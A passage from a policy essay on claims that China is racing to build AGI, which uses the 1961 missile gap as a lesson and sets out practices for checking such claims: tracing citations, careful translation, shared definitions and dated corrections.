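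American officials did become more confident. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric used the correction as a warning to Moscow, announcing publicly that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and historians generally think he did so partly to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed. An accurate correction can make a rival feel less safe, depending on who uses it and how.

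There is no equivalent of the Corona satellites for AGI. Their photographs in 1961 showed roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the claim that a country is racing to build AGI is also about its purpose, which pictures of data centres don't reveal. Evidence about purpose would have to come from budgets, orders and the people involved. The missile gap suggests that even good evidence would not stop an American programme once it had contractors and supporters in Congress.

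### Practices that help

Authors and officials can make race claims easier to check before anyone has to correct them. The most useful habit is to trace each citation to the first document and ask how its author knew. Doing this for Mahmood's testimony takes a few minutes and shows that a report and "independent reporting" may be a single accusation. It also shows that Anthropic's and Google's reports are separate and deserve more weight.

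Stating a speaker's rank helps only if the author limits the conclusion accordingly. The Select Committee gave Wei Shaojun's position but still attributed his aim to Beijing. It would have been accurate to write "A leader of China's chip industry association said" instead of "Beijing has been open".

Full translations protect against selective quotation because readers can see the speaker's doubts and the subjects that took up most of the speech. They should include the original term wherever the English is disputed, as CSET's translators did in their note on *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Quotations need particular care when they are translated back into their original language. Kuiken's remarks about data reached Guancha's readers through Reuters and a Chinese translator, and anyone who translated them back into English and presented the result as a direct quotation would be inventing his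 words.

Shared definitions are also useful within one country. The USCC published a glossary of AI terms in June 2026, and its chair, Randall Schriver, argued for "clear, common language" in the USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). Congress would benefit most if commissioners and committee chairmen used the distinction between AGI and general AI that Luong had already drawn for them.

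Authors who don't know whether AGI is coming can say "if". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect competition between the two countries without judging whether or when anyone will build it. This lets officials prepare for the possibility of AGI without first believing that China is racing. People quoting a paper can easily drop the "if", so it belongs in the sentence they are most likely to copy.

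Congress can also ask for evidence before voting for a programme. In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an official report on China's strength in AI within 180 days. Such a report would be more useful if it assessed strength and intention separately, and distinguished findings based on Chinese statements from those based on independent observation.

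Corrections also need dates, because the facts behind them can change. One argument that China is not racing to AGI is that Chinese companies give away most of their best models. In November 2026 the USCC reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced models. If the rules take effect and companies stop publishing their models, critics will have to revise that argument, and readers should expect them to do so openly. The USCC could set an example by adding a note to its 2024 recommendation, saying whether it still wants a race to AGI and what it now thinks China is doing.
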